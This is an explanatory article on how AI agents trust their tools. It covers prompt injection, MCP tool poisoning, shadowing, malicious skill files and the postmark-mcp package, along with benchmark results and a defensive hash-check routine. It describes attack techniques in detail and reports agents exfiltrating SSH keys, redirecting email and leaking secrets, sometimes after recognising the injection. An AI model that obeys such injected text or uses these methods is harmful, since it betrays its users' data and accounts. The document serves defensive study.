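# Trust between AI agents and the tools and models they call: checking tool outputs and keeping untrusted inputs from steering the agent

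## Agents, tools and the question of trust

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again until it has an answer for the user. The actions are calls to tools, which are functions or services such as web search, a calendar, an email account or a payment system. Sometimes the tool is another language model.

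Tools make an agent useful, but they also expose it to text from strangers. A search tool returns web pages that anyone could have written, and an email tool returns whatever people have sent. The agent has to read this material to do its job, and it reads it in the same stream of text as its user's instructions. Attackers already exploit this. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents ranging from access to private code repositories on GitHub to attackers using web-browsing agents to get into people's bank accounts. The problem of trust between agents and tools is how far an agent should rely on what its tools return, and how much it should let that material influence its actions.

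### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent has tools for searching a user's email, reading attachments, sending payments and sending email. The user asks it to find Acme's latest invoice in their inbox and pay it.

Before that request arrives, the program around the model has already assembled the text that goes ahead of it. This text includes a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a description of each tool, which gives its name, a plain-language explanation of what it does, and a list of its parameters. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a documentation page for developers, shows the template that combines the tool definitions and the developer's instructions into one system prompt. Some tool descriptions come from outside parties, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools.

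The model now produces either a reply to the user or a tool call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It outputs a tool's name and some arguments, here perhaps the email search tool with the query "Acme invoice", and ordinary code runs the search. That code adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. (In Anthropic's interface, the results travel inside a user message, in a block marked as a tool result.) On the second pass, the model calls a tool to fetch the attachment. On the third, with the amount and account number now in the conversation, it calls the payment tool. On the fourth, it produces a reply telling the user that Acme has been paid.

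The model gets the full text again on every pass. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how each new prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, begins with an exact copy of the old one and adds the latest tool call and its output at the end. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. So a sentence from a stranger's email that entered on the second pass is still in the prompt on the third, when the model chooses whom to pay. It stays there until the conversation ends or the program condenses the history to save space.

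### One stream of tokens

Everything the model reads at a given step is its context: instructions, user messages, tool descriptions, tool results and any stored memory. The model receives this context as a single sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for words and pieces of words. Special markers divide the sequence into roles such as system, user and tool. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and tool results rank lowest. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* states that tool outputs "should inform but not command" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026).

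But the markers are tokens too, and a model treats the words after a tool marker differently from the words after a user marker only to the extent that training has taught it to. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker more by how a passage sounds than by the marker around it.

This makes possible prompt injection, an attack in which text in the context makes the model act against the intent of its user or developer. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble reported the problem privately to OpenAI in May 2022. The public learned of it that September, when Riley Goodside, a data scientist, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a passage to translate into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain tricks, but the warning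 made no difference. A day after the first examples, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection.

The analogy is useful because SQL injection has a fix. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a web page asks for a username and the site's code pastes the answer straight into a query. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the username early, followed by a database command, such as one that deletes a table. The database then runs that command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The code sends the database a template with a placeholder, such as `select * from users where username = ?`, and supplies the username separately. The database fixes the structure of the query first, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value to compare.

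In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) trace the same fault back to early payphones, which signalled a hang-up to the exchange with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone, so people used it to make free calls. The phone system stopped this by separating the signals from the speech.

In 2022, Willison asked for language models to have two inputs as well, one for instructions and one for data. A reader replied that one of OpenAI's models already had separate fields for the instruction and the input, and that an attacker could still take it over through the input field. Separate fields do little good if the model gives their contents the same weight. In April 2023, Willison added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

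Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference between SQL injection and prompt injection to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser separate code from data. English has no grammar that separates instructions from information, and models have learned in training to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further and calls the comparison dangerous because it encourages engineers to wait for a fix that may never come. According to the post, a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

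Chen and colleagues are more hopeful. They think training can teach a model to separate instructions from data, as SQL's grammar does, although they acknowledge that their own system is not yet fully secure. Even if they are right, the model would only tend to keep the two separate, whereas a parser guarantees it. Even that guarantee did not end SQL injection quickly. David C dates the first descriptions to the 1990s and the peak of the attacks to around 2010.

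### When the attacker never talks to the model

In Goodside's examples, the attacker typed the text into the model's input. This is direct prompt injection, and the usual victim is the developer, whose application does something it should not. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect prompt injection, the variant that matters most for agents. The text arrives in content that the agent fetches, so the attacker needs no access to the conversation. They planted invisible instructions on a web page and showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat picked them up when a user had the page open beside it. The victim in this case is an innocent user. They compared processing such untrusted text to running arbitrary code.

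They also foresaw personal assistants that read an email containing instructions, look up private data and send that data out. The invoice agent is such an assistant. In what follows, attack A is an email that turns up in the search for Acme's invoice and tells the agent to forward the user's mailbox to an outside address. If the model treats this text as an instruction, it outputs a call to the send-email tool. The call is well formed, and the code that runs it has no obvious basis for rejecting it, because the user could have asked for the same thing.

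Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its maker's rules. As Chen and colleagues point out, jailbreaking involves two parties and prompt injection at least three: the maker of the model, the developer of the application, and an untrusted source of data. As a result, the injected text can look harmless. A filter for toxic or dangerous requests would find nothing in attack A, because people forward emails every day.

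### The confused deputy

The attacker in attack A doesn't need the mailbox password because the agent already has access. In computer security, "confused deputy" is an old term for a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. Staff wanted it to record statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one day a user entered the billing file's name. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

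The problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy could find no faulty line of code. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each name a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

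David C calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can repair the compiler, but there is no equivalent repair for a model that reads everything in one stream, so he advises limiting what the deputy can do when someone confuses it. The post passes on the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This would stop attack A, because a stranger who writes to the user has no right to read the mailbox. But applied strictly to the invoice task, the rule would also prevent the agent from paying Acme as the user asked, because Acme has no right to move the user's money.

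In the Tymshare story, the user typed a file name where a file name belonged and gave the compiler no rogue command.

In attack B, the attacker emails the user a forged invoice with Acme's logo, a plausible amount and the attacker's account number. The invoice contains no instruction to the agent. The agent searches the inbox, opens the attachment, reads the number and pays, doing what its user told it to at every step. A human bookkeeper could make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore list malicious data injection separately from indirect prompt injection, and one of their examples is an attacker who supplies the values for a financial transaction.

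### What the attacker controls and what is at stake

Narisetty and colleagues observe that arguments about whether a defence works are often about what the attacker can do, and they write down the assumptions now standard in the research. The developer's system prompt and what the user types are trusted. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, files, emails, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents.

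The attacker controls at least one of these untrusted channels. For the invoice agent, the attacker needs only the user's email address to do this. The attacker also knows how the system works, including its defences, and can keep revising the text until an attack succeeds. The attacker cannot alter the model's weights or tamper with any code outside the model that checks its actions (called a reference monitor in computer security).

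Attacks can compromise the integrity of an agent's actions and the confidentiality of whatever it can read. Integrity means that payments, messages and file changes happen only as the user intends. Attack B damages integrity by sending money to the wrong account. Attack A uses an unauthorised action to break confidentiality.

Trusted and untrusted inputs are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website secretly adds text to a passage that the user copies and then pastes into a chatbot, so the user's own message contains text written by the attacker. Kim and colleagues also consider hostile users, and internal attackers who can access the agent's memory or plant a hidden behaviour in the model. They regard an outsider who can only tamper with what the agent will later read as the most constrained of these attackers, and a highly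 realistic one.

### Authenticity, truth and authority

"Trust" covers three questions that have different answers: whether the source is authentic, whether the content is true, and whether the content is allowed to direct the agent.

A digital signature can show that an email really left Acme's mail server, which is strong evidence that the email is authentic. The account number in it may still be wrong, because a thief who has broken into Acme's mail system can send properly signed mail, and an honest clerk can mistype. A signature also doesn't give the sender authority over the agent. If Acme's real accounts clerk asked for a copy of the user's entire mailbox, the message would be authentic and every statement in it might be true, but the agent should still not comply, because it works for the user and not for Acme.

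Attack A therefore depends on the agent treating the email as having the authority to give it instructions, and it hardly matters who sent it. Attack B works when the agent believes false information, usually including a false claim about where that information came from.

Authority is the hardest of the three to define because it comes in degrees. By asking the agent to pay the invoice, the user gave whoever wrote it some control over how much money moves and to which account. Many everyday tasks work this way. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for agents under attack, includes requests to pay a bill stored in a text file and to invite someone to a Slack workspace at the email address on her website. An agent could do neither task if it let no outside text influence its actions.

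The user has reserved the choice of action. Attack A takes over that choice, whereas attack B only supplies a detail that the user left open. An agent that used tool results as information but never followed them as instructions would therefore resist attack A and still pay the forger. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, the attackers' goals are written as instructions to the agent, so a good score is evidence about attack A but very little evidence about attack B.

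## Tool descriptions: how they steer an agent and how to check them

An attacker who writes a tool description starts from a stronger position than the one in attack A, who had to wait for an email to turn up in a search. The description reaches the model before the user has asked for anything, and it often sits in the system prompt next to the developer's own instructions.

### How a description reaches the model

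Suppose the user of the invoice agent adds a currency converter because some suppliers bill in euros. The converter runs on an MCP server that someone else maintains, and the part of the agent program that talks to the server is the MCP client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the current specification that covers tools, sets out the exchange. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns an entry for each tool it offers. An entry for the converter might look like this:

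```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "description": "Convert an amount of money into another currency",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Sum to convert"},
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Target currency code"}
    }
  }
}
```

The client puts this text into the model's context, along with the entries for the email and payment tools, and the model reads it all on every pass through the loop. The model can't see the code behind a tool. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) points out that the model relies entirely on the descriptions when it chooses a tool.

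The description is free text. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, note that the protocol limits neither its length nor its content. The parameter descriptions inside the schema are also free text, so an attacker can write there too. (A malicious server can put instructions in its results as well, as any web page can.)

### Attacks through descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". The company built a tool that adds two numbers and gave it an extra text parameter with no obvious purpose. The tool's description contained instructions to read two files and pass their contents in that parameter. One file held settings, often including passwords, for the user's other MCP servers, and the other held the user's private SSH key, which gives access to remote machines. Cursor, a popular coding agent,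 read both files and sent them to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view left out the key.

In that experiment, the user wanted to use the adding tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* showed that a poisoned description can work even if its tool is never called. The description in the security firm's example claimed that the user's computer ran an obscure operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was a command that let anyone on the machine read and change the files in the user's home directory. The clients that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools. MCP's main safeguard is the user's consent to each tool call, but this attack does its damage through calls to tools the user already trusts.

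Invariant Labs demonstrated the same kind of interference between two servers, which it called shadowing. It connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with the adding tool. The adding tool's description said that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. Cursor then sent the user's emails there even when the user had named a different recipient. The log showed the change only in the call's arguments. In the invoice agent, the currency converter's description could contain a similar rule about which account number to give the payment tool, and the user would see an ordinary call to their own payment service.

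A careful user might read a tool's description before approving the server, but the server's operator can change the description afterwards. Invariant Labs called this a "rug pull" and compared it to an older problem in which someone publishes a harmless software package and then adds malicious code in an update.

Some publishers may only want agents to choose their tool over a competitor's. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) presents ToolHijacker, a method for writing descriptions that get a tool chosen. An agent with a large library of tools often uses a search program to make a shortlist, and the model then picks from it. ToolHijacker tunes the description for both stages, using a substitute model so that the attacker needs no access to the real one. Descriptions tuned on Llama 3.3 70B made GPT-4o choose the attacker's tool in 96.43% of attempts on a standard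 set of tool-selection tasks. The attack also succeeded 99.71% of the time against StruQ, Chen and colleagues' method for training models to keep instructions and data apart. Such training may be a poor fit for this problem, because a tool description is meant to influence the agent's choice. Once the agent picks the attacker's converter, the attacker can return any exchange rate.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

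Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of tool poisoning on real servers, *MCPTox*. They used 45 live MCP servers with 353 tools to build 1,348 malicious test cases, which language models drafted and people checked. Each case paired an ordinary request with one poisoned tool, whose description they added to the system prompt alongside those of the server's real tools. They counted an attack as successful when the model produced a call to one of the real tools that would carry out the attacker's action.

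Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in an average of 36.5% of the cases that gave a valid output. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off had the lowest, at 5.1%. Models almost never refused; Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these cases as failed attacks because they were not stealthy, but calling the poisoned tool is still unsafe.

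The most effective attacks changed one value in a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. These succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.7% for attacks that used a background rule to trigger an unrelated call. Wang and colleagues suggest that these attacks are hard for a model to notice because the call matches the request and only one argument is wrong. Changing the account number in the invoice example is an attack of this type.

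They also took attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. A description enters the context long before the relevant request, so the attack text has to include a condition for when to act. The InjecAgent texts lacked one. A model's resistance to instructions in tool results is therefore weak evidence that it will resist poisoned descriptions.

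The models in *MCPTox* are now old. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran a new test with 18 models, most of them more recent, and 45 scenarios of their own. They also tested eleven frameworks (the software libraries developers use to build an agent around a model) plus OpenAI's plain interface. Each agent had access to a legitimate server, a malicious server and a folder with a planted secret. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued a tool call that helped the attacker, such as one containing the attacker's address, or if the attacker's server received a request.

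By that measure 22.9% of the attacked scenarios succeeded, with large differences between models:

| Model | Attacked scenarios that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in 12.1% of the successes. This figure understates the danger, because in about half of the successes the agent called the malicious server's dummy tool that recorded the call but sent nothing on. A real attacker would control that tool and keep any data it received.

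Wang and colleagues had found that more capable models were often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. The 2026 results show no such general rule. Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much effort each company puts into safety training.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in *MCPTox* and 3.6% of the time here. The two tests use different scenarios and define success differently, so neither figure estimates how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use.

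Claude Fable 5's result excludes runs that the provider's content filter blocked before the model produced anything. If all of those runs had been successful attacks, the rate would be 13.5%. The researchers also took the scenarios from published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and didn't adapt them to each model. A low score is therefore good evidence about known attacks but weaker evidence about new ones.

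A model can identify an attack and still follow it. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the tool call anyway.

### Skill files

A tool description should only describe the tool, whereas a skill file is meant to give the agent instructions. A skill is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md`, which explains how to do a kind of task, such as making presentations. The folder sometimes also contains scripts for the agent to run. The system prompt holds only each skill's name, location and short description, and the agent opens the full file when a task seems to need it. Users can write their own skills, but they mostly install ones that other people have published.

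Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject* that many defences against prompt injection look for instructions where only data should be. That approach fails with a skill file made entirely of instructions, since the user installed it for the agent to follow. One of their examples is a presentation skill with a line, deep in its design advice, about uploading a backup of each edited file to a central server. This is a sensible precaution if the user's company runs the server, but the same text could send every document the agent edits to an attacker.

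Their benchmark uses 23 skills and 202 pairs, each matching an injected instruction with a user task. In 126 of the pairs, the instruction, like the backup, is acceptable in some settings and harmful in others. In the other 76, it is plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. The researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in each company's own coding agent.

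Without a policy on whether the action was allowed, agents carried out between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the context-dependent instructions. Some of this was reasonable, because the agent had no information that the backup server was hostile. Schmotz and colleagues therefore also ran each case with a system prompt rule forbidding the action. The rule reduced the rate for some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but barely changed it for others, such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

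Agents also carried out plainly harmful instructions. In single attempts, the rate at which they did so ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. An attacker can also try again. When the researchers placed each instruction at five different lines in the file, GPT-5.2-Codex carried out 61.1% of the instructions at least once, compared with 42.7% in single attempts on a somewhat different set.

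Context-dependent attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time when attackers put the harmful action in a script they added to the folder, compared with 53.8% when they wrote it in the skill file. Agents often ran the script without reading it. Attacks also succeeded more often when attackers controlled the short description, probably because it goes into the system prompt at the start. For three models under the policy that forbade the action, this raised the average success rate from 26.1% to 43.7%.

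These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well refuse more of the plainly harmful instructions. Better judgement alone won't resolve the backup case, because the agent needs to know who runs the server and whether the user's organisation has approved it.

### Checking a tool before the model reads about it

Invariant Labs, Trail of Bits and Schmotz and colleagues between them recommend most of the checks below. Whoever runs the agent can carry them out in this order:

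1. Establish who publishes the server, using a verified domain or account.
2. Show a reviewer everything the model will read, including the parameter descriptions and any invisible characters.
3. Store a hash of the approved description and schema.
4. Compare the hash whenever the client fetches the list, and withhold any new or changed tool until someone has reviewed it.
5. Add a prefix to each tool's name that identifies its server.
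6. Give each server only the files, passwords and network access that its job requires.
7. Run the server in a sandbox, an isolated environment stocked with fake secrets, and watch what it reads and sends.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text. If one letter of the text changes, so does the fingerprint. The third and fourth steps take only a few lines:

```
for tool in fetch_tool_list(server):
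    key = (server.id, tool.name)
    fingerprint = sha256(canonical_json(tool))
    if approved.get(key) == fingerprint:
        add_to_context(tool)
    else:
        hold_for_review(key, tool, fingerprint)
```

Here `server.id` is an identifier that the client assigned, and `canonical_json` writes the fields in a fixed order so that reordering them doesn't trigger a review. The hash covers every field in the entry, including the name, description and schema. The table of approved fingerprints starts empty, so a new tool goes to the reviewer just as a changed one does. Approving a tool adds its fingerprint to the table. The comparison has to happen before the text enters the context, since the model may act on a description as soon as it reads it.

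The check takes little work, because the client fetched the list at most once per session in all twelve set-ups that Shaikh and Montaruli examined. Yet none of the set-ups compared a new list with the previous one.

The protocol has two features that help clients keep tool lists current, but neither replaces this check. A server can notify clients when its tool list changes, but a malicious server can choose not to. The current specification also lets a server set a time limit, `ttlMs`, on how long clients may reuse a list they have fetched. When the time runs out, the client fetches a new list, but this mechanism doesn't compare it with the old one.

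The specification also allows a server to offer different tools to users with different access rights. A reviewer should therefore fetch the list with the same credentials the agent will use, or the server could return a clean list to the reviewer and a poisoned one to the agent.

### What the checks miss

A digital signature or a verified account proves who published a tool, but not that the tool is harmless, and it helps only if the user knows which publisher to expect. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* reports that attackers can register names that resemble well-known ones even where a registry verifies its publishers.

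A tool can become harmful after it has earned its users' trust, as happened with `postmark-mcp`. Postmark is an email delivery service with an official MCP server on GitHub. Koi Security, the company that found the malicious copy, says an outside developer took the official code and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked as users expected, and developers recommended the package to each other.

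According to The Hacker News (2025), version 1.0.16 followed on 17 September 2025. One extra line in it added the attacker as a hidden recipient of every email the agent sent. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports more than 1,643 downloads and lists invoices and password reset links among the material exposed. The developer has since deleted the package from npm.

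A publisher check on the first day could have exposed this package, because the npm account didn't belong to Postmark.

**Pinned descriptions.** Comparing hashes of the description would not have caught the extra line, because it was in the code that sent the email. Users who had also pinned the package version would have stayed on a clean release until they chose to update. But pinning the version only works for servers that run on the user's own machine. The operator of a remote server can change its code at any time without publishing a new version or changing the description.

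**Reviewing the text.** Shaikh and Montaruli built an automatic scanner that flagged descriptions containing commands, encoded text or more than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they legitimately mentioned another tool. Some of the attacks it missed arrived outside the description, and others were phrased as company policy or written in another language. Attacks that gave the instruction in Chinese or German and presented it as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0% of trials, so a reviewer who reads only English would miss some of the most effective text.

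Reviewers may also see different text from what the model reads. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines payloads written in characters that don't show up on an approval screen. Shaikh and Montaruli's Unicode-type attacks failed in all 209 trials, so the danger may be small for the models and texts they tried. In any case, such characters are easy to make visible.

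A language model can review skills, with mixed results. When Schmotz and colleagues asked models to screen skills, the models approved between 88% and 99% of the clean ones and caught most of the injected ones. But most of the models still rejected skills whose instructions the user's policy had explicitly authorised. Malicious scripts can also be hard to detect, and *PhantomSkill* (2026) describes a way to rewrite one so that it is hard to classify as malware even when someone inspects it.

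**Giving each server's tools their own name prefix** stops one server's tool from passing as another's. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, refuses to load two tools with the same name. This blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a name and lowered its overall rate to 16.6%, while nine of the other set-ups fell between 23% and 26%. But shadowing doesn't require a shared name. In Invariant Labs' experiment, the adding tool had its own name, and its description alone changed how the agent used the email tool.

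A server that can't open the user's files can still receive their contents from the agent. The adding tool never opened the SSH key file, because Cursor read it and passed the contents to the tool as an argument. Limits on a server's access therefore have to be combined with checks on what the agent sends in each call.

**Sandbox tests** show how a server behaves on the day of the test. A tester who tried any of the first fifteen versions of `postmark-mcp` would have found nothing wrong. A test email sent through version 1.0.16 might have revealed the extra recipient. A server can also delay malicious behavior until a certain date, or until it receives a request that looks like real work.

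*TRUSTDESC* proposes replacing the publisher's text with a generated, trusted description for the model to read. This deals with poisoned wording, but users still have to worry about what the code will do after the next update.

### What the protocol and the registry require

Most of the tool safety measures for clients in the Model Context Protocol specification are recommendations, marked SHOULD, rather than requirements, marked MUST. Clients should make clear which tools the model can use, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show a tool's inputs before sending them. If several servers offer tools with the same name, clients should tell them apart, for example with a prefix. The specification recommends against using the name a server gives itself, because two servers can give the same one. Its page on tools contains no requirement to sign, pin or hash a description.

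The protocol requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional labels that a server can use to mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. A post on the protocol's blog stresses that every annotation is a hint and is not guaranteed to be accurate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client that skipped confirmation for any tool labelled read-only would let the server decide when the user is asked for approval.

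The official registry does only the first of the seven checks. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that publishers must prove control of a GitHub account or web domain before they can use a server name tied to it. The registry, still in preview, stores information about servers and points to packages hosted elsewhere. It leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that draw on its listings. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says that the maintainers remove malware and spam but leave up servers with security vulnerabilities, and that users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

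Framework makers mostly think that checking tool descriptions is someone else's job. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, all of which rejected them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on MCP information unchanged. The maintainers of the MCP software kit said that protection against changed descriptions comes from "host-side review of tool calls", which makes the application that runs the agent responsible. For its AutoGen framework, Microsoft replied that an attacker "must already control the MCP server" and that the documentation describes such servers as trusted.

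Microsoft's argument is fairly strong for a server that runs on the user's own machine without a sandbox, because that server could open the SSH key itself without tricking a model into doing it. The argument is much weaker for a remote server. The stranger who runs the currency converter can reach the user's files, mailbox or bank account only through the agent, and a poisoned description is a way to do that.

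## Tool results that carry instructions

Anyone who can email the user can put text into a tool result, which is all attack A requires. The attacker does not need to publish a tool or a skill to reach the agent.

### Attack A, one call at a time

The attacker emails the user a message that mentions Acme and an invoice and includes an instruction to forward the user's mailbox. The mail server delivers it like any other message, and it may sit in the inbox for weeks. When the user asks the agent to pay Acme, the agent searches for "Acme invoice". The real invoice email and the attacker's email both match, so the search tool returns both, and the program adds them to the context.

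Normally the model would now fetch the attachment from the real email. If it treats the attacker's text as an instruction, it instead calls the send-email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. The damage happens when the program runs that call and sends the mailbox to someone else's server. Until then, the attacker has only changed some text that the model reads, and the program can still refuse the call without harming the user.

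Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, put this chain of events into symbols. Tᵤ is the user's task, M is the model, Cᵢ is the agent's i-th tool call and Oᵢ is the result of that call. In a normal run, the model chooses each call from the task and everything that has happened so far:

```
Cₜ₊₁ = M(Tᵤ, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, Oₜ))
```

The attacker replaces one result, Oₜ, with an altered one, O′ₜ:

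```
C′ₜ₊₁ = M(Tᵤ, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, O′ₜ))
```

In attack A, t is 1. O′₁ is the search result with the extra email, and C′₂ is the call that forwards the mailbox. The user's task, the model and the code are unchanged. The model reads the result of the altered call on its next pass, so one altered result can affect every later call and the final reply.

Yu and colleagues also observe that tools often return more than the agent needs. An agent looking up someone's email address might retrieve the whole contact entry, including a phone number, a description and comments. An attacker can hide an instruction in any of these extra fields. The invoice agent needs only an amount and an account number, but its search returns whole emails.

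OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from software security to name the ends of this path. A source is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In attack A, the inbox is the source and the send-email tool is the sink. An agent that could read email but not send anything out would still read the instruction but couldn't carry it out.

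### From open commands to office work

Goodside's 2022 examples were explicit commands to drop the task and do something else. Early attacks on agents were similar. In an example from OpenAI, someone edits a Wikipedia article to include instructions for visiting AI agents. Models not trained against such attacks would often follow the instructions. Models have since become harder to redirect this way. According to OpenAI, the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people.

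Its main example is an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email reads like a follow-up to a restructuring meeting and lists plausible chores, such as finalising job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department. One is to look up an employee's name and address. Further down, the email claims that the user's assistant is fully authorised to submit those details to a "compliance validation system" at an outside address.

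In testing, this email worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails about their new employee process. The rate applies only to that request, which also told ChatGPT to read and check every source it could find. That instruction probably made ChatGPT more likely to do what the email asked.

OpenAI reports that filters between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch attacks this well developed. Requests to send details to some system are common in office email, so to identify this one as an attack, a filter would need information showing that the company has no such compliance system.

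### How much the wording matters

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, measured how much wording alone can change a model's behaviour. Their agent had to summarise a web page. Its context also contained a canary (a fake secret planted to see whether it leaks) and a rule against revealing the secret or sending it anywhere except one trusted host. The attacker controlled only the web page. The agent took a single step, in which it could either finish or post data to a web address. The posting tool was a mock that recorded what the agent tried to send. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret after reading a clean page and leaked it after reading the poisoned one.

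The first set contained ten types of attack, most of them openly worded, including direct orders, hidden text and claims that a newer policy had replaced the old one. The second set had one plain control page and seven pages that presented the leak as a routine part of the job or made the attacker's host look like the trusted one. For example, one page asked the agent to append the secret to its summary as a checksum, a short code used to detect transmission errors.

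| Model | Trials that leaked, first set | Trials that leaked, reframed set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Leak rates differed widely between pages, which the averages don't show. gpt-4o leaked the secret in every trial when the page called it a checksum or a configuration value, and never when the page called it a required login field. gpt-4o-mini never leaked it when the page called it a configuration value, but did in 85% of trials when the page called it a login field. When Rahman and Kim slightly reworded the checksum page in five ways, gpt-4o's leak rate ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%.

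That average understates the danger, because an attacker can try several wordings and keep the best. Rahman and Kim calculate that three random wordings from their rewrites would give the attacker about a 96% chance of success. Inventing a new approach was much harder. When they wrote thirteen new pages around other excuses, gpt-4o leaked nothing in 130 trials. A page that works is therefore valuable to attackers, who can easily copy and vary it.

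To test whether the attack works by talking the model out of obeying its confidentiality rule, the researchers deleted the rule and ran both sets on gpt-4o again. The first set still never succeeded. The reframed set succeeded in 38.1% of trials, compared with 31.9% with the rule in place, a difference small enough to be chance, so the rule had little effect. Rahman and Kim conclude that gpt-4o ignored the open commands in the first set because they looked unrelated to the task, and followed the reframed ones because they looked like part of it.

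All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and Rahman and Kim say that the gap should be measured again as models change. They also tried some of the reframed pages on the ChatGPT product, which leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. The product may use a different model, and it adds its own instructions and safeguards, so the result doesn't show whether the underlying model has improved. They also checked for leaks only in ChatGPT's reply and didn't give ChatGPT a tool for sending data elsewhere.

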